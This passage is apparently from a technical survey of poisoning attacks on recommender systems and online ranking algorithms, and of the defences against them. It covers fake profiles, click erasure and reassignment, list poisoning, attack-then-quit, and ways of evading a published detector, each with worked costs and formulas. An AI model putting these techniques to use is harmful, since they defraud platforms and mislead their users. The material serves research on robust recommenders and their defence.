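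Zhang and colleagues tested ADT only on accidental errors, which they simulated with 10% random clicks on MIND. For matrix factorisation (MF), the errors lowered nDCG@20 from 4.57% to 3.55%. With ADT, it was 4.90% on clean data and 4.04% with the errors. ADT did not help SASRec, a neural network that predicts the next item. On data with the errors, SASRec scored 5.46% without ADT and 5.49% with it. On clean data, ADT lowered its score from 6.50% to 6.00%, but this drop is uncertain because it is no larger than the variation between runs.

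PLD did better. It changes how often training draws each record, based on the range of that user's losses. On MF, it reached 5.24% on clean data and 4.76% with the errors. The errors were random, so none of these results shows that trimming would stop fake users who all promote the same item.

### Adversarial training

Another approach changes the training objective without judging individual users. Adversarial Personalized Ranking (APR) trains the recommender to work even if its user and item vectors, also called embeddings, shift slightly in the worst direction:

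$$\min_{\Theta}\left[L(\Theta)+\lambda\max_{\lVert\Delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}L(\Theta+\Delta)\right]$$

Θ stands for all the vectors, L is the ordinary ranking loss, Δ is the shift, ε is its maximum size, and λ is the weight on the shifted loss.

Training usually begins with the ordinary loss alone. The program then shifts the vectors by ε in the direction that increases the loss fastest, which is almost the same step SharpAP uses to attack. It measures the loss at the shifted vectors, updates the original vectors to reduce both this loss and the ordinary one, and repeats.

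APR doesn't assume that fake profiles look a certain way, but it does assume that protecting against small shifts in the vectors also protects against fake users, which is doubtful. In the guitar example, the fakes have already moved the starting point to 0.60. If ε allows a shift of 0.05, training only covers scores between 0.55 and 0.65, and the honest value is well outside that range.

A fake user also changes the loss. Both L(Θ) and L(Θ + Δ) include the fake records, so the recommender learns to keep the fake users' preference for the target item even when the vectors shift. An attacker can add more accounts or concentrate them on one item, while ε stays fixed.

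Nevertheless, adversarial training often weakens attacks in experiments. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024) offer a theoretical explanation in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation*. They study a simplified recommender with one item, which each user either likes or dislikes. They prove that, after the same amount of ordinary training, one adversarial pass over the data makes a wrong prediction less likely than one more ordinary pass would. This holds for both clean and poisoned data, provided ε is small enough.

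This theorem explains less than it seems to. With ε = 0, the objective is 1 + λ times the ordinary loss, so each step is 1 + λ times as large. Some of the advantage after a fixed number of passes therefore comes from faster training and would occur without any perturbation. Also, with only one item, there is no ranking in which a target item could rise.

### Extra protection for exposed users

APR allows the same size of shift for every user, although most attacks reach only a few users. To study which users are affected, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Shortest Plank*, attacked recommenders trained on the Gowalla data on visited places. Every 30 passes, they checked whether a target item had entered each user's top 50. Most users were never affected, and almost none were affected at all ten checks.

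The affected users tended to be those whose own records the model fitted best. A model that has closely learned a user's habits can also learn a false link between those habits and the target item. This complicates trimming, which treats low loss as a sign of good data.

VAT uses each user's loss to estimate how exposed that user is to attack, then trains with larger perturbations for the more exposed users. In the reported experiments, it cut attack success by 21.53% on average and improved the underlying model's recommendations by 12.36%. VAT assumes that users the model fits closely remain more exposed, so an attack that succeeds against poorly fitted users would reach the people it protects least.

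PamaCF, the method in the other 2024 paper, instead adjusts the shift to the length of each user's vector. Zhang and colleagues report that it reduced attack success by 44.92% compared with the best competing defence and improved recommendations by 13.84% over the unprotected model. Both papers claim that protection does not reduce accuracy.

### Defensive profiles

An operator can also add fake users of its own. Adversarial Poisoning Training (APT) creates n extra profiles and chooses them to make the training loss as small as possible:

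$$\min_{\Theta}\;\min_{|D'|=n}\;L(D\cup D';\,\Theta)$$

D is the collected data, including any fakes, and D′ is the set of extra profiles. These profiles are meant to reinforce the patterns of ordinary users and so dilute the attacker's influence.

This works only if honest users determine most of what the model has learned. That is likely for popular items, but an obscure target may have more fake buyers than real ones. In that case, profiles that fit the model's existing patterns could reinforce the false pattern. Adding these profiles also changes the recommendations when there is no attack.

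### Results against fixed attacks

Zhang and colleagues compared several of these defences on MIND against a bandwagon attack, in which fake profiles combine the target item with popular items. LLM4Dec uses a language model to find fake users before training, and ADVTrain perturbs the sequence of items in a user's history. The last column shows the attack's remaining effect on the target's nDCG as a percentage of its effect on the undefended model.

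| Model and defence | nDCG@20, no attack | nDCG@20, attacked | Target's gain remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| MF, no defence | 0.69% | 0.67% | 100% |
| MF with GraphRfi | 0.67% | 0.65% | 91% |
| MF with LLM4Dec | 0.68% | 0.68% | 45% |
| MF with APR | 0.70% | 0.71% | 47% |
| MF with APT | 0.65% | 0.63% | 84% |
| MF with PamaCF | 0.71% | 0.73% | 11% |
| SASRec, no defence | 6.50% | 6.34% | 100% |
| SASRec with GraphRfi | 6.35% | 6.29% | 81% |
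| SASRec with LLM4Dec | 6.39% | 6.31% | 72% |
| SASRec with LoRec | 6.52% | 6.72% | 4% |
| SASRec with APR | 6.14% | 6.09% | 106% |
| SASRec with ADVTrain | 6.33% | 6.36% | 125% |

PamaCF did best on MF and LoRec on SASRec. APT reduced accuracy the most when there was no attack, lowering MF's nDCG by 6%, and it removed only a sixth of the target's gain from an attack. On SASRec, the target gained slightly more with APR and ADVTrain than with no defence, so results for one type of recommender do not carry over to another. The defences also slowed training. APR and PamaCF made each pass over MF's data about 30% slower, and GraphRfi more than doubled the time.

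The MF results have a serious weakness because the model was not fully trained. Its clean score of 0.69% is less than a sixth of the 4.57% it reached in the same survey's test with random errors. Zhang and colleagues explain that they limited MF's training because, after more passes, the target items scored too low for a useful comparison. This means the attack had little effect on a fully trained version. PamaCF's 11% was therefore measured on a weak recommender that few operators would deploy.

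SharpAP is a harder test. Xie and colleagues tried APT, PamaCF and the removal of suspected fakes by principal component analysis (PCA) as defences against it on MovieLens-1M, again with 60 fake users. The table gives the share of real users whose top ten included a target film.

| Attack and recommender | No defence | PCA removal | APT | PamaCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RevAdv on BPR | 1.25% | 1.21% | 1.13% | 1.19% |
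| RevAdv with SharpAP on BPR | 1.81% | 1.62% | 1.54% | 1.46% |
| RevAdv on LightGCN | 1.86% | 1.84% | 1.70% | 1.67% |
| RevAdv with SharpAP on LightGCN | 2.59% | 2.41% | 2.53% | 2.16% |

All three defences reduced the hit rate, but SharpAP's was still higher under the best defence than RevAdv's with no defence. Xie and colleagues also added SharpAP to two other attacks. In five of the six combinations of attack and recommender, the improved attack under its most effective defence beat the original attack with no defence.

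Some users would see the target films even without an attack. RevAdv's reported gains over the unattacked models imply that these baseline hit rates are about 1.1% for BPR and 1.5% for LightGCN. On LightGCN, SharpAP therefore reached about 64 additional people, and PamaCF reduced this to about 38. On BPR, PamaCF removed roughly half of the attack's gain. These estimates assume that PamaCF doesn't change the baseline rates.

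The defences were no more reliable when the attack aimed to promote popular films to women but not to men. On LightGCN, the two groups' hit rates differed by 3.5 percentage points without an attack and by 6.3 under the SharpAP attack. The PamaCF defence reduced the difference to 5.2, so more than 60% of the increase remained.

Xie and colleagues suggest that SharpAP evades defences because its fake users are spread out among real ones, while RevAdv's form tight clusters. Their LightGCN results for PCA removal don't support this explanation. Clustered users should be easier to find, but PCA removal lowered RevAdv's hit rate by only 1%, compared with 7% for SharpAP. Many of the differences between defences are also no larger than the variation between runs in the paper's main experiments. The table doesn't report ordinary recommendation quality, so readers can't tell whether or how much the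 defences reduce it.

### Attacks designed with the defence in mind

In the SemanticShield, MIND and SharpAP comparisons, the attackers did not tune their profiles to the defence, as an adaptive attacker would. Against robust training, an adaptive attacker would train the surrogate model with the same defence and choose the profiles that work best on it. Against a detector, the attacker can generate many profiles and keep only those that pass.

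SemanticShield's code is public, which makes such an attack easier to plan. On MIND, SemanticShield missed about one fake in 180. If its misses are random, an attacker could generate about 180 profiles for every one that passes, which takes little computation. Targeting the first-stage filter would be simpler, because the language model never examines users who pass it. The attacker could make each profile different enough from all the others and include enough popular items. These changes might weaken the promotion, but the published tests do not measure by how much.

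Some attacks partly fit this description. Yang and colleagues built a detector into RAGAN, but it pushes the generator to produce profiles that look genuine in general, not ones that pass a particular platform's checks. *Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles* (2025) also describes training a generator against a detector. FAP, a separate detector that searches the graph of users and items for anomalies, caught few of the resulting profiles, although its success varied during training.

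Mao and colleagues say that adversarial training has yet to be tested against attacks like IndirectAD, which use very few accounts. Such attacks also leave a detector with fewer fake accounts to find than larger attacks do.

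## Fake clicks against rankers that learn while in use

An operator who trains a ranker on stored data can look for fake users before training. There is little time for this when a ranker learns while in use, because each click can change the next list. An attacker can also change what honest users see, and so prevent the clicks that would correct the ranker's errors.

### Regret and upper confidence bounds

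Let S_t be the list of K items, out of L, that the ranker shows in round t. If f(S) is the number of clicks that a list S gets on average, and S* is the list that gets the most, the regret, or expected loss of clicks, over T rounds is

$$R(T)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(f(S^*)-f(S_t)\bigr)\right]$$

If the best list gets an average of 0.5 clicks per visit and the ranker always shows one that gets 0.4, it loses 100,000 clicks in a million visits. This loss is called regret, and here it grows linearly with the number of visits, T, because the ranker loses an average of 0.1 clicks at every visit. A ranker that learns has sublinear regret, written o(T), which means that its regret per visit shrinks towards zero as T grows. Several well-known rankers have regret proportional to log T, which only doubles between the thousandth visit and the millionth.

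Golrezaei and colleagues count only the clicks of real customers, since the platform earns nothing from fake users. They also take the worst case over everything the fake users might do.

Many rankers use upper confidence bounds (UCB) to decide which uncertain items to try out. For every item a they calculate

$$U_a(t)=\hat{w}_a+\sqrt{\frac{\alpha\log t}{N_a}}$$

where N is the number of times users have examined the item, ŵ is the share of those times that they clicked on it, and α is a constant greater than 1. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty. The ranker shows the K items with the highest totals, records the clicks and recalculates.

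Suppose α is 2 and 1,000 rounds have passed. An item with 400 clicks from 800 examinations has a score of 0.50 + 0.13 = 0.63. An item with 30 clicks from 100 examinations has a score of 0.30 + 0.37 = 0.67, so it ranks higher despite its lower average. If users keep ignoring it, its average and its bonus both fall, and it soon drops down the list.

CascadeUCB1 applies this rule to the cascade model. It counts every item down to the clicked one as examined, or the whole list if the user clicked nothing. In the position-based model, clicks don't show which items a user examined, so PBM-UCB estimates N for each item from the propensities of the positions where it appeared.

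### An error that real customers never correct

Golrezaei and colleagues show how this rule can fail with only two products. Every real customer who examines product one clicks on it, while only half of those who examine product two do. Customers look only at the top product and then leave, whether or not they clicked, so the best ranking has product one on top.

If the fake users only click on product two, its estimate will not stay high for long. A high estimate keeps the product on top, where real customers examine it and bring the estimate down. An estimate that is too low does more lasting damage, because the ranker stops showing the product and gets no new information about it.

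The fake users therefore click on nothing for the first 2 log²(T) visits, which makes both products look bad. For the next 2 log²(T) visits, they click on product two whenever it is on top and never click on product one, and then they leave.

With a million visits and α = 2, each phase lasts about 382 visits. During the phase without clicks, the ranker tries each product about 191 times. In the next phase, product two's score rises after its first click, so the ranker keeps it on top and its average reaches 0.67. Once real customers arrive, that average falls towards the true value of 0.5. Product one's average is still zero and its bonus reaches only 0.38 by the millionth visit, so it never returns to the top. The platform loses about 500,000 clicks because of 764 fake visits.

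Golrezaei and colleagues proved that, in this two-product case, a number of fake users proportional to log²(T) can make UCB's regret grow linearly in T. They also found the weakness in simulations of more general settings, and designed two rankers, FAR and FORC, to withstand fake users.

The example depends on customers ignoring the second position. If those who rejected product two went on to look at product one, half of all customers would click on product one, and the ranker would correct its error within a few hundred visits. But in a large catalogue, most items are not on the list, and an item that the attack pushes off it gets no clicks, however far down users read.

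The attacker also has to supply nearly all the early visits. If a quarter of the visitors during the attack had been real, product one would have kept an average of about 0.25. Its growing bonus would probably have returned it to the top after tens of thousands of visits, and real customers would have kept it there. An established product is even harder to displace. If product one already had 10,000 real clicks from 10,000 examinations, the fake users would have to ignore it more than 10,000 times to bring its average below 0.5.

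### The same approach with a longer list

*Observation-Free Attacks on Online Learning to Rank* (Chattopadhyay, Karamchandani and Moharir, 2025) describes a similar plan for promoting several items at once. The attackers see only their own sessions. One proposed use is for ordinary people to coordinate to promote socially beneficial content that attracts few clicks.

The group chooses K items, including its targets, and first clicks on nothing until every item's upper confidence bound has fallen below a threshold w, which must be lower than the true click probability of every chosen item. Against CascadeUCB1, the group then promotes the chosen items one at a time, because the cascade model allows only one click per session. When the group stops, the chosen items are above the threshold and all the others are below it. Honest clicks then keep the chosen items above w, so the ranker keeps choosing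 them over the others.

The test ran for 500,000 rounds, each showing a list of three films chosen from ten in MovieLens. Simulated users clicked at rates derived from the films' ratings. The group controlled the first 11,265 rounds and promoted the films ranked fourth, seventh and tenth in popularity. Regret rose from about 2,200 clicks to 147,300. At the published click rates, the chance that a real user clicks on anything falls from 56% to 28%.

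Chattopadhyay and colleagues prove that the attack needs a number of rounds proportional to log T, but the constant can be very large. Against CascadeUCB1, the phase without clicks lasts about

$$\frac{L\,\alpha\log T}{K\,w^2}$$

rounds. In the test, w was 0.08 and this phase lasted 10,260 rounds. With w at 0.01, to suit items that only slightly more than 1% of users click on, it would last about 656,000 rounds, longer than the whole experiment. With 1,000 films instead of ten, it would last about a million. On a large catalogue, "log T" fake sessions can therefore mean more sessions than the platform gets from real users.

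### Changing the list that users see

In the paper that defines the position-based and cascade models used here, Wang and colleagues set the attacker a harder goal, which is to keep the target in first place in all but o(T) of T rounds at a total cost of o(T). As T grows, the target ranks first in nearly every round and the average cost per round approaches zero.

One of their attacks, list poisoning, changes the ranker's list before the user sees it, without altering the clicks. The attacker first adds 2K − 1 items to the catalogue that are less attractive than anything already in it. K − 1 of them are fillers, which may appear beside the target. The other K are even less attractive and serve as replacements. Whenever the ranker's list contains an item other than the target or a filler, the attacker shows the user a replacement instead. The ranker does not detect the change, so it attributes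 the user's reaction to the original item.

Suppose the list has two places and the ranker chooses two bestsellers. The user sees two dull replacements instead and clicks on neither, so the ranker records that the user ignored both bestsellers. When the ranker tries the target, the user actually sees it and sometimes clicks on it. A check for impossible click patterns would find nothing, because real people made the clicks and they follow a natural pattern.

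This works against any ranker that has sublinear regret and exactly one best list to find. Under attack, the best list appears to be the target followed by the fillers, and a ranker that learns well will find it. The cost is the number of items replaced, and Wang and colleagues bound it by

$$C(T)\le\frac{K\,R(T)}{\Delta_{\min}}$$

where Δ_min is the smallest number of clicks the ranker can lose in one round by showing a list other than this apparent best one. A ranker with lower regret is therefore cheaper to attack, because it gives up the other items sooner and leaves the attacker with less to replace.

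In the cascade model, all orders of the same K items have the same chance of a click, so low regret does not guarantee that the target comes first. Wang and colleagues prove the result for CascadeUCB1 separately, but the guarantee is weak for realistic numbers. With 50 items, five places and a million rounds, the target is guaranteed first place in about 740,000 rounds if its click probability is 0.5 higher than that of every item the attacker adds. If the difference is 0.2, the formula gives no guarantee.

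The attack did better in simulations than this bound suggests. With 50 items and five places, it brought the target to the top of the list for all five rankers tested, both on synthetic data and on clicks simulated from MovieLens. In the position-based model, the ranker TopRank took about 500 rounds to settle on the target, and BatchRank took about 60,000. Both rankers have to tell the target apart from the fillers, which takes longer when the target and fillers are almost equally attractive.

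### Attack, then quit

BatchRank and TopRank are vulnerable to a simpler attack because they normally don't revisit a decision that some items are better than others. BatchRank shows every item a fixed number of times, then splits the items into a better and a worse group if the evidence is clear enough. After that, it ranks the whole better group above the worse one and compares items only within each group. TopRank compares pairs of items and records that one is better than the other once it has enough evidence.

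Wang and colleagues' attack-then-quit method changes the recorded clicks until the ranker makes the decision the attacker wants. In each early round, the attacker records a click on the target if it is on the list and erases all other clicks. After enough rounds, BatchRank has an estimate of 1 for the target and 0 for everything else, so it puts the target alone in the top group. The attacker can then stop, because the target will stay first whatever honest users do.

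For BatchRank, changing clicks in 16L log(T) rounds is enough for the attack, where L is the number of items and T is the total number of rounds. With 50 items and a million rounds, that is about 11,000 rounds. If the list has five places, the attacker changes at most about 55,000 clicks. In the simulations, the target item was in first place for nearly the whole run, longer than with list poisoning.

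Upper-confidence-bound rankers make no permanent decisions of this kind and are harder to manipulate this way. In the test by Chattopadhyay and colleagues, a version of attack-then-quit that clicked on the targets from the start caused regret of about 15,100 clicks against CascadeUCB1. This was roughly a tenth of what their own attack caused with the same number of manipulated rounds. Their attack clicked on nothing in over 90% of its rounds, to lower the estimates for all items except the targets.

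Wang and colleagues also tried two simple attacks on upper-confidence-bound rankers, neither of which kept the target item in first place. One erased the clicks on all other items for 2,000 rounds, and the other recorded a click on the target whenever it appeared.

### Why erasing a rival's clicks can backfire

Erasing a click on a rival item affects only the rival's estimate when a system shows one item at a time, but in a list it can also lower the estimate of the item the attacker wants to promote. Wang and colleagues warn of this problem in the cascade model, where a click also indicates which items the user did not examine.

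Suppose a rival is ranked first and the target second. Of 100 users, 60 click on the rival and leave. The other 40 examine the target, and 12 of them click on it. The ranker correctly estimates the target's click probability at 12/40, or 0.30. If the attacker erases the 60 clicks on the rival, those 60 users appear to have read the whole list and clicked on nothing.

| What the attacker does | Rival's estimate | Target's estimate |
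|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60/100 = 0.60 | 12/40 = 0.30 |
| Erases the rival's clicks | 0/100 = 0 | 12/100 = 0.12 |
| Moves them to the target | 0/100 = 0 | 72/100 = 0.72 |

*Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Click Feedback* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) solves this by moving clicks between items. The attacker sees every list and every click, and can change the clicks before they reach the ranker. The paper measures the attacker's effort by the number of changes. The attacker chooses K − 1 companion items at random and tries to fill the list with these and the target. In the cascade model, the attacker erases a click on any other item and gives it to the next companion or target below, if there is one. Reassigning the click keeps one click in the session, as the model requires.

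A click is either there or not, which complicates the choice of when to erase one. Earlier attacks on systems that show one item could subtract any amount from a reward, such as 0.3. Rounding every such amount up to a whole click would be costly, while rounding down could let a rival back in. Zuo and colleagues instead keep each rival's average below a cautious estimate for the target:

$$\hat{\mu}_{\text{rival}}(t)\le\hat{\mu}_{\text{target}}(h)-2\beta(h)-\Delta_0$$

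Here β is a margin for chance errors, which shrinks as the target collects more data, and Δ₀ is an extra gap that the attacker chooses. The value h is the latest round, up to and including the current one, when the attacker could meet this condition by erasing at most one click from the data available at that round. Zuo and colleagues prove that, with this choice of h, the attacker can always satisfy the condition with valid clicks. For lists, the attacker applies the same condition to every item in the chosen set.

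Against both PBM-UCB and CascadeUCB, the target is on the list in all but o(T) rounds, with an amount of click manipulation that grows like log T. Unlike in Wang and colleagues' attacks, the target need not come first. For PBM-UCB, the bound on the amount of manipulation also depends on how often users look at the last place. The bound is about a hundred times as large if they look there 10% of the time instead of always.

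In another version of the attack, the attacker does not need to know which ranker the platform uses. The attacker erases each click on a rival item with some probability. If users click on the rival 50% of the time and on the target 20% of the time, erasing 60% of the rival's clicks makes their click rates look equal. The attacker erases somewhat more to allow for errors in these estimates. This attack alters more clicks than one designed for a particular ranker, and the proof covers only rankers that show inferior items in at most about log T of the T rounds.

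The published experiments tested attacks on PBM-UCB over 100,000 rounds, with 16 synthetic items or 100 from MovieLens. A simple attack that erased clicks on everything except the target failed, even though the number of clicks it erased grew in proportion to T. Other items must always fill the rest of a list with eight or ten places, so the attacker always has more clicks to erase. Choosing random items to accompany the target in the list solved this problem. Selecting carefully which clicks to erase then reduced the number erased by another 50% on the synthetic data and 40% on MovieLens.

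Chattopadhyay and colleagues later tested the cascade version on their ten films. By changing 2,927 clicks, it caused almost as much regret as their own attack did in 11,265 rounds. Watching honest users' clicks therefore reduced the manipulation required by about three-quarters.

### Rankers that learn through duels

These rankers keep a separate estimate for every item, which is impractical for a search engine with millions of documents. Dueling bandit gradient descent instead learns the weights w of a scoring function that applies to all documents and queries. In each round, it adds a small random change u to the weights and mixes the results of the old and new versions into one list. If the new version supplied more of the documents that the user clicked on, the weights move a short way in that direction:

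$$w\leftarrow w+\eta u$$

where η is the size of the step. Oosterhuis (2019), in *Optimizing Ranking Models in an Online Setting*, describes it as the basis of all the methods for online learning to rank from the previous decade, until Pairwise Differentiable Gradient Descent took a different approach and learned considerably faster in simulations.

Fake sessions count as much as honest ones in deciding duels. If an attacker clicks only on documents from sites with a certain address format, versions of the ranker that favour this format win more often. The resulting change in weights affects every query. But the method keeps trying random changes, so honest duels could push the weights back once the attack stops. By contrast, honest clicks can't restore an item that a CascadeUCB1 ranker has stopped showing, because users no longer see it.

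Bamrara's University of Virginia master's thesis, *Poisoning Attacks on Online Learning to Rank* (2021), tested a "naive intersection attack" and a "frequency attack" on dueling bandit gradient descent. Both are meant to steer the algorithm towards a ranker of the attacker's choice, and the thesis concludes that the algorithm is not robust to them. *Attack and Defense on Dueling Bandits* (2025) studies simpler learners that repeatedly choose two items to compare. The attacker interferes after the learner has chosen a pair, which the paper calls a relatively underexplored kind of attack on these learners.

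### Adding sessions or altering other people's

A click farm can add its own sessions, but erasing or changing other people's clicks requires control of their devices or their connection to the ranker. Someone with access to the platform's own click records might have easier ways to promote a product. In *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) object to most earlier attacks on systems of this kind for the same reason. They argue that an attacker on a restaurant app can register fake accounts but cannot keep overwriting the ratings of thousands of real customers.

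The attacker only adds false records, each with a value that a real user could have given. The system recommends one item at a time using upper confidence bounds. The attacker waits until each rival of the target item has appeared a set number of times, then adds enough bad ratings to push the rival's average below a cautious estimate of the target's average. If the timing is right, the rival's confidence bonus stays too small for the system to recommend it again before round T.

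In a test with ten films and a million rounds, the system chose the attacker's target, the least popular film, 99.68% of the time. The attacker waited until each of the nine rivals had appeared about 346 times before adding fake records, and those appearances account for nearly all of the other rounds. Spreading the fake records over batches of at most ten per film worked equally well. But when the same number of fake records arrived at random times, the system chose the target only 0.02% of the time.

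Timing the records requires knowledge of the system's current averages and counts, which platforms rarely publish in full. An attacker who cannot see them can instead take over the early traffic, as in the plans of Golrezaei and of Chattopadhyay and their colleagues. The attacks therefore require quite different kinds of access:

| Attack | What the attacker must see | What the attacker must change or add |
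|---|---|---|
| Two-product attack of Golrezaei and colleagues | Own sessions | All of the first 4 log²(T) visits |
| Chattopadhyay and colleagues | Own sessions | All early visits, 11,265 in the test on CascadeUCB1 |
| List poisoning of Wang and colleagues | Every list | Items on honest users' screens, plus 2K − 1 new items |
| Attack-then-quit of Wang and colleagues | Early lists | All clicks in the early rounds |
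| Zuo and colleagues | Every list and click | Selected clicks of honest users |
| Zeng and colleagues | The system's averages and counts | Fake records at the right times |

Attack-then-quit is more practical than it first appears. The attacker ignores what honest users clicked, so a click farm that supplied all the early sessions could produce the same click record without altering anyone's clicks.

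Wang and colleagues suggest that a malicious browser extension could carry out list poisoning. But the extension would change lists only for people who had installed it, while the proof assumes that the attacker can change every list. Suppose that users click on a rival 50% of the time, on its replacement 5% of the time and on the target 30% of the time. If 5% of users have the extension, the rival's measured click rate falls only to about 48%. To bring that rate below the target's 30%, more than 44% of users would need to have the extension.

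Zeng and colleagues assume that an attacker can submit feedback on any item at any time, as a reviewer often can, but a fake visitor to a ranked list can click on or ignore only the items that the ranker shows. They also assume that the system accepts every record without filtering and makes the same recommendation to everyone. A personalised recommender might learn from the fake accounts without changing its recommendations much for users with dissimilar histories.

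## Online ranking algorithms that tolerate a share of fake clicks

A few hundred fake visits can make an upper-confidence-bound ranker rate a good product as poor. Researchers have designed rankers that are slower to rate products this way, and have proved limits on how much regret a given number of fake users can cause.

### Wider intervals when the number of fakes is known

The simplest defence assumes that the operator knows F, the number of fake users, or at least an upper limit on it. Golrezaei and colleagues call their version Fake-Aware Ranking (FAR). After η customers have examined a product, FAR trusts its measured click rate only to within

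$$w=\sqrt{\frac{\log(2L^2T^2)}{\eta}}+\frac{F}{\eta}$$

where L is the number of products and T the number of visits. The first term allows for chance. The second allows for the fakes, since F false records out of η can shift the measured rate by at most F/η.

FAR only has to determine which of two products has the higher click rate, not the exact rates. If the highest plausible rate for product i is below the lowest plausible rate for product j, FAR draws a permanent arrow from i to j. It fills the list from the top, each time choosing a product with no arrow to any product not yet placed. If several qualify, it chooses the one with the least feedback. TopRank keeps a similar graph but orders the qualifying products at random, so it can take longer to learn about a product that few customers have examined.

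In the two-product attack with 764 fake visits, each product has about 382 records when the fake visits end. F/η is then 2, so the interval covers every possible click rate. FAR therefore draws no arrow and keeps alternating the two products while it collects better evidence from real customers. After about 5,400 records for each product, it permanently ranks the right one first. By then it has lost about 2,500 clicks, compared with 500,000 for the unprotected ranker.

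The proven limit for this case is about 6,900 lost clicks, but it grows quickly with the catalogue because the proof allows up to 8F lost clicks for every pair of products. Fifty products form 1,225 pairs, so with about 100 fake users the limit exceeds a million lost clicks, which is more than the total number of clicks a million visits could yield.

FAR also depends on a good estimate of F. If the estimate is too low, fake users can cause a wrong arrow, which is permanent. If it is too high, FAR keeps showing poor products longer than necessary, even when nobody attacks.

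### Parallel levels when the number is unknown

Fake-Oblivious Ranking with Cross-Learning (FORC), from the same paper, does not need to know F. It runs about log₂ T learners, called levels, in parallel. The idea comes from *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018), which applies it to bandits, learners that show one item at a time and see only the reaction to that item.

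For a million visits, FORC has 20 levels. At each visit, it picks one at random to choose the ranking, with level 1 picked about half the time, level 2 a quarter of the time and level 10 about once in 1,000 visits. Of 1,000 fake users, about 500 land on level 1 but only about one lands on level 10. With 50 products, the proof shows that levels 10 and above are very unlikely to receive more than 32 fake users each, so their intervals only have to allow for about that many.

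The fast levels are unreliable and the slow ones take a long time to learn, so FORC passes information both ways. When a slow level settles the order of two products, all faster levels copy the arrow into their graphs. If the arrow contradicts a faster level's earlier results, it creates a loop in that level's graph. FORC then discards the graphs of that level and all faster ones, and these levels use the next slower graph that survives.

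Level ℓ also learns from the faster levels' feedback, weighted by 1/2^ℓ, so at level 10 the 1,000 fake records from faster levels count as less than one. In simulations on synthetic data, FORC did better than FAR, although only FAR was given the number of fakes.

### Removing items one position at a time

FAR and FORC order the whole catalogue, whereas Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions*, studied rankers that choose K of the L items for a list. Their method bars an item from position k once k other items are clearly better. For example, a film that is clearly worse than two others can no longer appear first or second, but it can still appear third. Each position goes to the permitted item with the fewest observations.

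CascadeRKC applies this rule when the operator knows the total corruption C, roughly the number of false sessions. It runs a fast copy of the method and a slow one, which it uses with probability 1/C, so the slow copy encounters only about one false session on average. The slow copy also has wider intervals, and any item it removes is removed from the fast copy too. CascadeRAC does not require knowing C. It runs about log T copies, each used half as often as the one before, and passes removals from slower copies to faster ones.

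Xie and colleagues tested both on 500 synthetic items over a million rounds, with lists of five. During 100,000 of these rounds, the attacker could erase clicks on everything except the least attractive item. The attacked rounds came in ten blocks of 10,000 spread over the run in one test, and all at the start in the other. RBA, in the last row, is an older ranker designed for feedback that an adversary controls entirely.

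| Ranker | Regret, attacks spread out | Regret, attacks at the start |
|---|---|---|
| CascadeRKC | 2,499 | 68,876 |
| CascadeRAC | 4,930 | 72,468 |
| CascadeUCB1 | 23,290 | 134,457 |
| RBA | 31,318 | 81,415 |

When the same number of attacked rounds was moved to the start, CascadeRAC's regret rose almost fifteenfold and was only 11% below RBA's. The first test spread the attacks out, which gives these methods a large advantage because they never bring back an item they removed during the honest rounds.

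### Epochs and medians

Ghaffari and colleagues propose two more rankers. One of them, CascadeCBARBAR, is adapted from an earlier algorithm and works in epochs. After each epoch, it estimates how far every item falls short of the best item and shows the weaker ones less often in the next epoch. It never drops an item completely, so the effect of false clicks fades over later epochs.

However, with 500 items and lists of ten, the published formula makes the first epoch last over a billion rounds. The version in the experiments finished an epoch within 40,000 rounds, so it must have used much smaller constants than those in the proof.

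Their main proposal, M²UCB-V, changes how the ranker estimates click rates. It records a 1 when a user clicks on an item and a 0 when a user examines it without clicking. It then divides the item's records at random into blocks with an odd number b of records and takes the median of each block. For zeros and ones, the median is simply the majority value. If the true click rate is p, the chance that clicks form the majority is

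$$q_b(p)=\sum_{r=(b+1)/2}^{b}\binom{b}{r}p^r(1-p)^{b-r}$$

With blocks of 3 and a click rate of 0.1, the probability that a block's median is 1 is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, so the average of the medians is much lower than the click rate. A calibration step corrects this by finding the click rate that would produce the observed average, which turns 0.028 back into 0.1. The ranker then orders items by upper confidence bounds based on the calibrated rates.

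The version for a known C first shows every item 10C times, so that at most a tenth of each item's records can be false. When C is unknown, M²UCB-V runs copies tuned to C = 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on, and drops those that perform clearly worse.

The medians are meant to filter out false records, which should be a minority in every block, but this does not work for clicks. If a block has one false click and two honest records of an item with a click rate of 0.1, clicks form the majority whenever either honest record is a click. This has a probability of 0.19, compared with 0.028 if all three records were honest. The proof fails because it assumes that a minority of false records leaves the distribution of the median unchanged.

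The median step removes none of the false clicks. Each record is a zero or a one and the blocks are random, so apart from chance, the average of the medians depends only on the overall share of ones. Suppose an item has 100 clicks in 1,000 honest records, and an attacker adds 100 false clicks. The plain average rises from 0.10 to 0.18. Clicks are now the majority in 8.7% of blocks of three, which the calibration also converts to 0.18.

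The proof also needs blocks of more than 15 log s records for an item with s records in all, which is over 100 per block when s is 1,000. Whether the item's click rate is 0.1 or 0.2, the chance that clicks form the majority in such a block is below one in a billion, so the medians are almost certainly all zero and the estimator cannot tell the two rates apart. The factor 1/q_b′, which measures how much the calibration magnifies errors, grows rapidly with the block size, but the proof treats it as a constant, which hides this problem.

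### The bounds compared

The regret bounds below come from the papers that introduced each algorithm. Later summaries can differ. For example, the comparison table of Ghaffari and colleagues lists CascadeRAC's bound under corruption as the bound for FORC. Δ is the smallest relevant difference between two click rates, and the bounds omit constant factors.

| Algorithm | Must know F or C? | Regret without false clicks | Added by false sessions |
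|---|---|---|---|
| FAR | Yes | L² log(LT)/Δ | L²F |
| FORC | No | L² log T log(LT)/Δ | L⁴F log(LT)/Δ |
| CascadeRAC | No | KL log T log(LT)/Δ | KL²C log²(LT)/Δ |
| CascadeCBARBAR | No | K²L log²T/Δ | KC |
| M²UCB-V (claimed) | No | L log T/Δ | LC |

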